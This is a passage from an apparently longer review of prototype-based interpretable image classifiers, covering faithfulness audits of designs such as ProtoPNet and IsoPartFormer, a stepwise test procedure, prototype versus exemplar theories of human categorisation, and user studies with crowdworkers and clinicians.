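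| Design | Original accuracy | Isolated | Isolated and retrained | Cross-part change | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
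| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

The fall from the first column to the second overstates the leakage, because the transformers had not been trained on isolated regions and might have handled them badly even without leakage. Retraining helps separate the two causes. PDiscoFormer recovers nearly all its accuracy, so its parts contain most of the information it needs, even though the original network also used evidence from outside them. ProtoPNet recovers only to 54.3%, which suggests that its regions don't contain enough information for its original accuracy.

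ProtoViT's accuracy falls almost to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 species. This is partly because its regions are small. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the larger parts from their own model, its accuracy reached 44.8%.

The evidence that remains after a highlighted region is removed has been attributed to the rest of the picture. But some of it may be a minimum that any picture would score, since even poor matches earn some similarity under ProtoPNet's original formula. ProtoViT's evidence changes little when the other regions are removed, and most of it also remains when the highlighted region is removed. The region and the rest of the picture may contain the same evidence, or much of the score may be constant. Scoring a blank picture would help distinguish these possibilities.

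### IsoPartFormer, a model with isolation built in

The same paper presents IsoPartFormer, which uses a transformer to encode each part of an object in isolation, during both training and use. The program first finds the object's outline, crops the picture to it and divides the object into six parts. It learns this division without part labels and uses the same six parts for every class. Some evidence lies in the relation between parts, such as a head and wing that are distinctive only together, so the last layers also process each of the 15 possible pairs. The display shows that evidence as coming from the pair.

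Each class has a learned prototype for every part and every pair. Part k contributes

s · wₖ · (cos − 1)

to the class total, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the part's vector and the prototype, wₖ is the share of the object that the part covers, and s is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes 0 and anything less contributes a negative amount. Suppose s is 20 and the head covers 30% of the bird. A cosine of 0.9 for species A gives −0.6, and a cosine of 0.7 for species B gives −1.8, so the head favours A by 1.2. The pairs work in the same way, with equal shares, and the class total is the exact sum of all the contributions. The display also shows matching parts from training photographs, but these only illustrate the comparison, because the prototypes are learned vectors.

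Isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the same model under full attention. On birds, the largest version scores 91.9% with isolation and 92.6% with full attention. A version with a transformer the same size as PDiscoFormer's scores 90.7%, so the result doesn't depend on size alone.

Tomczyk and colleagues then removed each part from 200 bird photographs and compared the actual effect with the contribution stated in the explanation. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other designs. A breakdown of the model's components in the same paper gives 0.90 for the finished model. SOP scored 0.04 despite leaking very little, so low leakage doesn't guarantee that the stated contributions are right.

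In a swap test, the program replaced one part with the same part from a bird, car or aircraft of another class. Evidence from the inserted part alone then supported the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%.

The breakdown also shows that fine-tuning a pretrained transformer can make its explanations less faithful. With frozen weights and full attention, an early version had a correlation of 0.53 between claimed and actual effects, and isolation alone raised it to 0.85. Fine-tuning the finished design with full attention gave the best accuracy but a correlation of only 0.31, because the transformer learned to take more evidence from other parts. Builders should therefore repeat their faithfulness tests after every round of fine-tuning.

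### What the audit leaves untested

All the audited models are transformers, and all the pictures are everyday photographs of subjects such as birds, cars and pets. Nobody has yet shown how much isolation would reduce accuracy on medical scans, where the meaning of a spot may depend on the tissue around it. Convolutional networks would need a modified audit, since they work on a full grid and can't just leave patches out.

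IsoPartFormer also isolates the parts only after the program has found them. The program uses the whole object to draw their boundaries, and each weight wₖ depends on the object's total visible area. If a branch hides the tail, the head becomes a larger share of the visible bird, so its contribution changes even though its pixels are the same. Tomczyk and colleagues report a cross-part change of zero, which can hold only while the outline and the parts stay fixed.

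The audit also does not show which property of a part produced the match. The network may have matched a bird's head by its colour, its shape or a texture that no birdwatcher would notice. Nor does the audit test whether people see the same similarity, which the paper examines only in a pilot study with 33 participants.

### Consistency, stability and other automatic scores

Papers on prototype networks often report two scores that Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. Both require photographs in which people have marked the positions of parts such as the beak and tail. To compute the scores, a program centres a box of fixed size on the point where a prototype matches best and records which parts fall inside.

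A prototype is consistent if its box contains the same part, such as the beak, in enough of the test images of its class, usually at least 80%. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that meet this threshold. The stability score measures how often a prototype's box still contains exactly the same parts after the program adds noise to each image.

The scores measure only where the box falls, not what produced the similarity. A prototype whose box always lands on the head would get a perfect consistency score even if its similarity came from the wing. The design by Zhu and colleagues has a consistency of 63.0 and a stability of 79.3, the best scores among the designs that Tomczyk and colleagues compared with their own. Yet the correlation between its claimed and actual effects is only 0.23. PDiscoFormer is less consistent, at 49.2, but its correlation is higher, at 0.34.

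The scores also depend on how the program draws the box. Carmichael and colleagues raised one network's consistency score from 48.1 to 66.9 by correcting the map from grid to pixels, without changing the network or the size of the box. They criticise the standard 72-pixel-square box because it ignores how much of the picture affects each grid cell. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) derives its prototypes after training and reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points above those of earlier designs, so a high score is no evidence that a network learned to classify by prototypes.

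The scores still help find prototypes that nobody could interpret, such as one that matches the head in one photograph and the tail in the next. Nauta and colleagues use purity for a similar purpose in PIP-Net. Purity is the share of a prototype's patches that overlap the same marked part. Schlinge and colleagues offer 22 automatic measures in an open library, QuanProto, which draws prototypes with PRP instead of enlarged heatmaps. But the field has no standard set of measures, which Elhadri and colleagues list among its open problems.

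### A test procedure

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work. No study has established a pass mark for any of them, so the builder should set pass marks before seeing the results. The builder should also test on images not used in training and report results for each dangerous class separately.

1. Recalculate the class total from the numbers on display. The explanation fails if they don't add up, or if the omitted prototypes contribute more than the margin between the two leading classes.

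2. Calculate the receptive field behind each box. If it fits inside the box, the location is certain. If it extends further, as it will with most encoders, the box is unproven and the remaining steps decide.

3. Replace the trained prototypes and the last layers with random values, and draw the explanation again. If the boxes hardly move, they reflect the picture or the drawing method more than what the network learned. IsoPartFormer passed a version of this test, as the correlation between its contributions before and after fell to zero.

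4. Paint over the region on display. A failure is a similarity that stays near its original value, or falls no further than it does when the program paints over a random region of the same size. Score a blank picture too, to find the minimum. If the explanation fails, redraw the region with PRP and repeat the step, because the fault may lie in the drawing.

5. Keep the region and change everything else, using a plain colour, blur and noise in turn, and then the search for damaging changes that Sacha and colleagues used. The explanation fails if the similarity changes substantially or the box moves. Failing only the search suggests a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Failing with plain colour or blur suggests leakage in ordinary use, though the builder should check that all three replacements agree, since an artificial background can itself confuse an encoder. Retraining with masked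 pictures may repair the fault.

6. For a transformer, encode the regions in isolation and measure accuracy, then retrain the last layers and measure it again. If accuracy returns, the regions hold enough information and the builder can use the isolated version. If it stays far below the original, as with ProtoPNet and ProtoViT, the regions can't support the decisions that the model attributes to them.

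7. Remove each region in turn and compare the effect on the class total with the contribution claimed for it. Then swap in the same region from an image of another class. A low rank correlation means that the stated contributions are a poor guide to what drives the result. If a replaced region still counts as evidence for the original class, the evidence came from somewhere else in the picture.

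## How people judge category membership

A person who reads a prototype explanation also compares the new case with something in memory, though not necessarily as the model does. Psychologists have two main theories of how people do this. According to prototype theories, people compare a new object with a summary of each category, usually its average member, while exemplar theories say they compare it with the individual members they remember.

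### Typical members and averages nobody has seen

Early theories held that people learn a definition for each category. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that most everyday categories don't work that way. People rate some members as better examples than others, and many categories have no set of features that defines them. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, illustrate this with birds. Robins are typical birds and fly, while penguins are birds but don't fly. In experiments, people confirmed the category of typical members faster than that of atypical ones.

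These findings don't show that people store an average of a category's members. Rosch (1978) herself warned in *Principles of Categorization* that typicality judgements do not imply any particular theory of what people store.

Experiments with dot patterns gave better evidence for stored averages. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele took an original pattern for each class and made variants by moving its dots at random. People learned to sort the variants without seeing the originals. In experiments of this kind, people later classified the originals almost as well as the variants they had studied, and better than other new variants. After several days, their accuracy had fallen more on the studied variants than on the originals. The usual explanation was that people remember both the average and the individual patterns, but forget the individual patterns faster.

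### Medin and Schaffer's context model

Medin and Schaffer showed that stored examples alone could explain both results. An original pattern resembles many of its stored variants, so people can classify it correctly even if they haven't stored the original itself. Forgetting makes the stored variants harder to tell apart. This reduces accuracy more for a studied variant than for the original, because much of the studied variant's advantage came from matching its own record exactly.

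Medin and Schaffer's context model multiplies similarities across features. A match on a feature counts as 1 and a mismatch as a number between 0 and 1. If every mismatch counts as 0.3, two objects that differ on two features have a similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Because the values are multiplied, one important difference can outweigh many matches. Their example is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways, but people don't judge it to be one. The probability of choosing a class is the new object's total similarity to that class's stored members, divided by its total similarity to all stored objects.

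In a test of the model, 32 people saw cards with shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. Each feature had two possible values, written here as 1 and 0. Class A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and class B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The most typical card for class A would be 1111. Card 1110 differs from it on one feature, and card 1010 differs on that feature and one more. Theories that use averages therefore predict that 1110 will be easier to learn than 1010, unless people completely ignore the additional feature.

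The context model generally predicts the opposite. Card 1110 has one close neighbour in its own class and two in the other, while 1010 has two in its own class and none in the other. With 0.3 for every mismatch, the calculation for 1110 is

A: 1 + 0.3 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.57; B: 2 × 0.3 + 0.027 + 0.008 = 0.635; probability of A = 0.71

For 1010 the totals are 1.654 and 0.297, which gives a probability of 0.85. People did find 1010 easier, averaging 3.3 errors during training compared with 4.9 for 1110. On a later test without feedback, the difference was in the same direction but too small to be reliable.

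### Nosofsky's generalized context model

In the 1980s Robert Nosofsky extended the model to features that vary by degree, such as size or brightness. His generalized context model (GCM) has three formulas. In one common version they are

d(x, y) = Σ wₘ |xₘ − yₘ|

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / Σ s(x, y)

In the last formula, a runs over the stored members of class A and y over everything stored. The weight wₘ is the attention a person gives to feature m, and the weights add up to 1. They work much like the relevances in LVQ. The sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For features with only two values, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by exp(−c · wₘ), as in Medin and Schaffer's rule. For example, if c is 4 and a person divides their attention equally between two features, a mismatch on either one multiplies the similarity by 0.14. If they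 give 90% of their attention to the first feature, a mismatch there multiplies it by 0.03 and a mismatch on the second by 0.67.

Nosofsky also used the summed similarities to explain typicality, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*. On this account, a robin seems typical because it resembles many remembered birds.

A small example shows where the theories' predictions differ. Class A has stored members at 0 and 10 on a single scale, class B has members at 6 and 8, and a new item is at 9.5. Let c be 1.

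| Point for comparison | Class | Distance from 9.5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 9.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | A | 0.5 | 0.6065 |
| 6 | B | 3.5 | 0.0302 |
| 8 | B | 1.5 | 0.2231 |
| Average of A (5) | A | 4.5 | 0.0111 |
| Average of B (7) | B | 2.5 | 0.0821 |

The probability of A is 0.6066/(0.6066 + 0.2533), or about 0.71, when calculated from the four members, and 0.0111/(0.0111 + 0.0821), or about 0.12, when calculated from the two averages. As with the faulty pumps, the average of class A falls where the class has no members.

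How much the two theories' predictions differ depends on c. If c is 0.1, the four members give 0.46 and the two averages give 0.45. Both theories therefore predict almost the same behavior for a person who can barely tell the remembered items apart. An experiment to distinguish the theories needs people who have learned the items well and classes whose members lie far from the average.

### Do people start with averages?

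Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that experimenters had mostly used small, poorly separated classes and examined performance only at the end of training. Under those conditions, people may memorise every item. Smith and Minda used larger classes and followed people throughout training.

In Smith and Minda's first experiment, 32 students sorted 14 nonsense words such as "gafuzi" into two classes of seven. Each class was built around a typical word, and most of its other words shared four or five letters with it. For half the students, each class contained an exception that looked more like the other class. Smith and Minda fitted the prototype and exemplar theories to each student's answers in blocks of 56 trials. They measured misfit by adding the squared differences between the predicted and observed proportions for the 14 words, so a lower total means a better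 fit.

| Experiment and stage | Classes | Averages | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, trials 1–168 | with exceptions | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| First, trials 1–168 | without exceptions | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Second, trials 393–560 | with exceptions | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Second, trials 393–560 | without exceptions | 0.43 | 0.20 |

In Smith and Minda's first experiment, the prototype model, which uses class averages, fitted better early on, but by the end there was no statistically significant difference between it and the exemplar model. In the second experiment, they trained another 32 students for longer, and the exemplar model fitted clearly better over the last 168 trials. The prototype model's early advantage reappeared only for classes with exceptions. Smith and Minda concluded that people often start with averages and gradually come to rely on remembered examples. With small, poorly separated classes,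 however, the exemplar model fitted better from the start.

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that the prototype model's early lead came from how Smith and Minda turned similarity into answers. Smith and Minda's exemplar model gave each class a probability in proportion to its summed similarity, but people often give the favoured answer more consistently than that. Nosofsky's fuller version raises each sum to a power γ before dividing. In the example above, a γ of 3 raises the probability of A from 0.71 to 0.93 without changing anything in memory. Nosofsky and Zaki found that, with this addition, the exemplar model could account for Smith and Minda's results and predicted people's answers to new items better than the prototype model did. Smith and Minda had fitted the models only to the words the students were learning, which is a weaker test of how people would classify a new case.

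A third possibility is that people start with simple rules. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) found that people first relied on single features and later behaved more as exemplar theories predict. Smith and Minda had found that the best one-letter rules fitted their data far worse than averages did. The early strategy probably depends on the material, since a single letter is less noticeable than a colour or a size.

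Later studies have not settled the question in favour of exemplars. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, 71 people first memorised particular pairings of animals and scenes, which should have encouraged them to use individual memories. Even so, averages best described how 41 people classified items, exemplars best described only 14, and neither theory did better than chance for another 15. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, accuracy on new items fell steadily with their distance from the average. People were not reliably more accurate on studied items than on new ones at the same distance.

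Some models store something between a single prototype per category and every example. SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, starts with one cluster and adds another when it predicts the wrong category for an item. Suppose it receives the items of the worked example in the order 0, 6, 8, 10. The item at 0 starts a cluster for A. The item at 6 belongs to B, but the only cluster predicts A, so the item starts a cluster for B. The item at 8 joins that cluster. The item at 10 is closest to B's cluster but belongs to A, so it starts a second cluster for A. The model ends up with two stored points for A and one for B. The Varying Abstraction Model, which *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes, can also merge some examples and keep others separate. Such models can explain why different experiments favour different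 theories, but their flexibility also makes them harder to refute.

### Rocks and everyday photographs

Researchers who use photographs first need to find out which features people rely on, because photographs, unlike nonsense words and coloured shapes, aren't made up of a few features that the experimenter chose.

*Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar, 2020) compares the two kinds of model using photographs of igneous rocks. The researchers derived eight features, including lightness, grain size and shininess, from people's similarity judgements, and added five that people had rated directly, such as the presence of holes. Participants learned ten kinds of rock from nine photographs each, then took one test immediately and another a week later. The researchers expected the large classes and the delay to favour prototypes,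 which are averages of each class's members.

The tests included ordinary new rocks and edited versions of the studied photographs (rotated, cropped and made lighter or darker). All of these were about equally far from the class averages, so a theory that uses only averages predicts similar accuracy on all of them. In both tests, people did best on the studied photographs, next best on the edited versions and worst on the ordinary new rocks. Adding rote memory to the averages would explain the success on the studied photographs but not on the edited versions. The GCM also fitted the detailed pattern of errors much better, although it predicted lower accuracy on ordinary new rocks than people achieved.

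Broad classes of rock are even harder to represent by averages. In 2017, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues found in *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* that igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks are each scattered among the others. People learned scattered classes better when they also learned the subtypes within them.

In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used a far larger and more varied set of pictures. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people, about 50 for each of 10,000 small photographs. People chose among ten classes, including bird, cat, ship and truck. They agreed on most pictures but were divided on some, such as blurred animals that could be cats or dogs, so a good model had to predict the share of people who would choose each class.

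Battleday and colleagues tried five ways of turning a picture into numbers: the raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, and the internal vectors of three neural networks. For each, they compared how well averages and exemplars predicted people's choices, adjusting the weights of the features to fit those choices. The choice of features mattered much more than the choice between averages and exemplars. Both predicted people's choices well with vectors from DenseNet or AlexNet, two networks trained to classify pictures, and badly with the other three sets of features. Averages did about as well as exemplars, provided the averages had adjustable weights. In simulations with artificial classes, exemplars did better than averages as the number of training cases grew if there were few features and the class boundaries were complicated, but the two did equally well with many features.

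This explains part of the difference between the two studies. The rocks had 13 features, while the networks' vectors had up to about a thousand numbers. The rocks were also new to the participants who classified them, while participants in the other study had known cats and trucks since childhood. Nobody can list all the cats a person has seen, so Battleday and colleagues had to use a collection of photographs instead.

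The study by Battleday and colleagues may make averages look better than they should. DenseNet and AlexNet learned to arrange pictures so that simple boundaries separate the classes, which is ideal for averages. With raw pixels, which are not arranged this way, averages did as well as exemplar models, but neither predicted people's answers well. The best models based on averages also had separate weights for each class. Battleday and colleagues did not try exemplar models with that much freedom because the computing would have taken too long. Their results show that averages can predict people's answers to everyday photographs, but not that people store averages.

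Collecting similarity judgements, as Nosofsky and colleagues did, shows more directly which features people use. However, the number of possible pairs rises steeply, from 64,620 for 360 rocks to nearly 50 million for 10,000 photographs. *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (2020) instead trained the features and the classifier together, and reported a better fit to people's choices than ordinary networks achieved.

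### Why similarity may not be enough

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity explains little until someone specifies which features count. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and one could list many more features they share. People use what they know about the world to choose the relevant features. In Murphy and Medin's best-known example, a man jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. Observers may conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, even if he does not resemble any drunk person they remember.

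Attention weights address part of this objection, because a model can learn from examples which features to ignore. But the weights don't show why a feature matters. They can change only the importance of features already in the model, so they can't supply a cause the model doesn't represent.

Lance Rips showed in 1989 that people can judge an object to be more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. People told him that a round object midway in size between a US quarter and a pizza was more like a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because coins have a fixed size and pizzas don't. A model can reproduce that choice if it measures distance relative to the variation within each class. For example, a three-inch disc is two inches from a one-inch coin and nine from a 12-inch pizza. If coins typically vary by a hundredth of an inch and pizzas by three inches,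 the disc is 200 units of variation from the coin and three from the pizza. The most flexible prototype models in Battleday and colleagues' study account for variation in this way.

In another of Rips's studies, a bird-like creature came to look like an insect after contact with hazardous chemicals. People judged it more similar to insects but still more likely to be a bird. Rescaling the creature's visible features can't reproduce the category judgement, because people used its history. Asking a doctor which of two scans looks more like a patient's is therefore different from asking which diagnosis the patient has.

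Similarity models also make a questionable prediction about how people generalize as they see more examples. *Is Generalization General?* explains that the GCM predicts broader generalization, because each new example adds to the total similarity. A Bayesian theory by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths predicts narrower generalization, because if a category extended well beyond the examples seen so far, some examples from outside that range should have turned up. Earlier experiments had found both patterns, depending on whether people were learning one category or two.

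### The same theories as classifiers

The theories differ in how many points they store for each class, and so do the classifiers.

| Stored for each class | Theory of people | Classifier | Probability of A at 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average | Prototype theory | Nearest average | 0.12 |
| A few points | SUSTAIN, Varying Abstraction Model | LVQ with several prototypes, prototype networks | 0.88 |
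| Every case | GCM | Nearest neighbour, case-based reasoning | 0.71 |

The last column shows the results of applying the GCM's formulas to the points in each row, again with c = 1. The points in the middle row are A's two members, stored separately, and B's average. The classifiers may use other formulas.

Psychologists usually define a prototype as an average, but an LVQ prototype need not be one. Unlike nearest neighbour, the GCM sums a new case's similarities to all the stored cases in each class, which favours large classes. If a new baby were equally similar to every record in the Tehran newborn file, the GCM would give a 9% probability of death, because 9% of the babies in the file died.

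ProtoPNet adds the scores of separate parts, whereas the context model multiplies them, so when one part matches badly in ProtoPNet, the class loses only that part's score. Medin and Schaffer call models that add evidence this way "independent cue" models and contrast them with their own multiplicative rule. Such a network could classify a mannequin as a person if enough parts matched. IsoPartFormer scores pairs of parts, so it can take some combinations into account.

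A classifier and a person may apply the same formula to different features. Suppose every ship in a set of photographs is at sea. A person compares hulls and a network compares water, and both apply the GCM with the same sensitivity. Their answers could agree on every picture in the set, and the formula would then fit both sets of answers very closely. A photograph of a ship in dry dock would reveal the difference, because the hull still matches but the water is missing.

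## Testing the model's comparisons on people

A similarity gap like the one in the ship photographs doesn't show up in a network's accuracy, so people have to look at the pairs the network matches to find it. A builder can test three things with them: whether the matched pairs look similar, whether the pairs help people predict the model's answer or notice its errors, and whether people make better decisions with the pairs than without them. A good result on one test is only weak evidence about the others. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis because every pair looks convincing.

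### Do matched pairs look similar to people?

An explanation by matching assumes that two image patches are close in latent space exactly when they look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this assumption can fail in both directions. They trained ProtoPNets on the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs with three encoders.

In their first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head. They then searched for pixel changes, of at most 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, that would move the match to the bird's stomach. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, and the network still classified it correctly, but the head prototype now matched the stomach even more closely than it had matched the head. Such changes are unlikely to arise by accident, so this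 result matters most where somebody has a reason to attack the system.

The second experiment involved no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 species at random, saved their photographs as low-quality JPEG files, and trained networks on these together with the unaltered photographs of the other species. JPEG compression leaves traces that people barely notice. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs of the selected species, first compressed and then in their original form. Without the traces, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The networks had learned to use the compression as evidence of species, but the display showed only two matching image patches of birds. The same thing could happen in medicine if one hospital supplied most of the scans of a disease and compressed its files more than other hospitals did.

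Hoffmann and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested several kinds of visual explanation on 950 crowdworkers, in 19 studies of 50 people each. In the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree studies, participants also rated how similar each matched pair looked. For ProtoTree, those ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another. Agreement would give a negative number here, presumably because rank 1 is the model's closest match. Neither ProtoPNet figure was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues concluded that there was a gap between people's similarity judgments and the model's. The evidence for a gap is weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree, because the reported p-values fit a calculation on only ten points, which could easily miss a moderate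 relationship.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to HIVE's method. People use rating scales differently, and the rectangles on display can include areas that the prototype didn't respond to. They outlined the area of strongest response instead and asked for simpler judgements. Crowdworkers saw two matched pairs at a time and chose the one whose outlined regions were closer in meaning, with "both" and "none" as further options. In a separate task with the same layout, they judged whether the outlined part of a prototype was a good reason for saying what the picture showed. A third task asked them to guess the model's answer. The pictures came from three collections: birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. (SPARROW is a ProtoPNet variant whose training aims at prototypes with a single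 clear meaning.)

| Design | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Model's answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People found the matches similar less than half the time for every design, although the researchers used only the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. The figures may be slightly low, since someone who found both pairs similar might have picked only the closer one. But TesNet scored 95% when people judged the prototypes themselves in the same format, so a clear prototype evidently doesn't guarantee a match that makes sense.

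Davoodi and colleagues explain the gap by noting that training only requires the network to place an input nearer to a prototype of the right class than to any prototype of another class. If those distances are 5 and 7, the classification is right even though neither prototype is close. On the cats and dogs, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with a single prototype for each of the seven classes, but the prototypes it matched to the inputs looked very unlike them.

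*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a bird classifier kept 85% accuracy with pictures of cars as its prototypes. The picture displayed for a prototype therefore may not show what the prototype responds to. Someone who sees two pictures presented as a match will look for what they share and can usually find something, such as a curved edge or a patch of the same colour. A viewer can tell that something is wrong when a bird is matched to a car, but would not notice an equally meaningless match between two birds or two scans of the same organ.

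### Predicting the model and catching its errors

HIVE's main tasks tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds. They compared the two prototype models with Grad-CAM, a post hoc method that draws a heatmap over the picture, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heatmap.

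| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet misled people least of the four, but they still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and its users accept and reject predictions at the ProtoPNet rates. They would catch 93 of the 200 errors and accept the other 107. They would also reject 214 correct predictions, more than twice the number of errors they caught. If they replaced each rejected prediction with a guess, they would end up with fewer correct answers than if they had accepted every prediction.

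Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example decision tree correctly, so confusion about decision trees did not cause ProtoTree's poor result. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to identify the first step in ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with, but participants still did no better than chance at judging whether the prediction was right.

The last column is weaker evidence about safety than the others. For the two prototype models, the four-way task covered only images that the model had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether people could find the right class when the model was wrong. With Grad-CAM, people's success rate was 71.2% when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong.

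The third task in Davoodi and colleagues' study shows that people can follow how the network adds up its evidence, but not that they understand its comparisons. Participants saw the ten prototypes with the highest scores, each with a class number and a relative confidence, and guessed the model's answer correctly for 96% of ProtoPNet's explanations. But if seven of the ten prototypes have the number 3 beside them, anyone can answer "3" without looking at the pictures. Participants did badly with ProtoPool because its classes share prototypes, so the numbers beside them indicated several classes.

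The researchers also left out images for which ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the model's classification. For ProtoPool, ten prototypes reproduced 12% of classifications, and 100 of its 202 reproduced only 39%.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study with 33 participants, based on HIVE's tasks, to compare their model, IsoPartFormer, with Grad-CAM and two other part-based models, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. With IsoPartFormer, participants picked the true class from four candidates 43.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% for Grad-CAM, 39.4% for ProtoViT and 25.3% for PDiscoFormer. They correctly predicted IsoPartFormer's answer 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT, the next best.

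The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, or three from each person. If so, participants gave 43 correct answers with IsoPartFormer and 40 with Grad-CAM, a difference that means very little. Only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer was statistically significant. Even with the best explanations, participants chose the wrong class more often than the right one. The results fit the idea that more faithful explanations are easier to use, but the pilot is too small to establish this.

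### Clinicians with and without prototypes

HIVE's participants had no training in identifying birds and no stake in getting them right. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype network with medical staff in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*. The network sorts EEG recordings from intensive care into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Each of its 45 prototypes is a real recording. There are five for each class, and one for each pair of classes because many recordings fall between two patterns.

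Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. Whether they had help the first or second time was random. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight people improved. They also took longer with help, at 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

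The preprint *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022) gives the individual results. The five people who worked unaided first scored an average of 27 percentage points higher with help, and the three who started with help scored 20 points higher with it. Practice therefore can't account for most of the improvement. Participants also missed fewer seizures, the dangerous class, but they still missed about 35% with help, compared with 55% without it.

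We can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the prototypes. The screen displayed the new recording, a matching prototype with the name of its class, and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for all six classes. A participant who ignored the prototype and copied the tallest bar would also have improved, provided the network was right more often than the participant. One user wrote that "it is useful to have the probabilities". Another thought that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable" EEGs. Even a prototype that matched badly might have helped by showing a typical example of its class. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the result is weak evidence about ambiguous cases, where a network is more likely to be wrong.

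*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial that includes the missing comparison. The trial used a version of ProtoPNet adapted to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar each assessed 65 images in three stages: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and the matching prototypes.

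Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the prototypes. The second drop was not statistically significant. Adding the prototypes helped six of the ten people and made four worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. A 95% confidence interval for the average change, calculated from those ten changes, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Most of the measured gain came from the estimate. Everyone also saw the prototypes last, so practice may have contributed to the final improvement.

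The clinicians' comments suggest why they differed. One said that seeing which parts of the image the model used improved their "trust and understanding". Another found that the heatmaps and boxes were often unrelated to the test image. A third lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its estimates, and that person's error rose by 4.4 days. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

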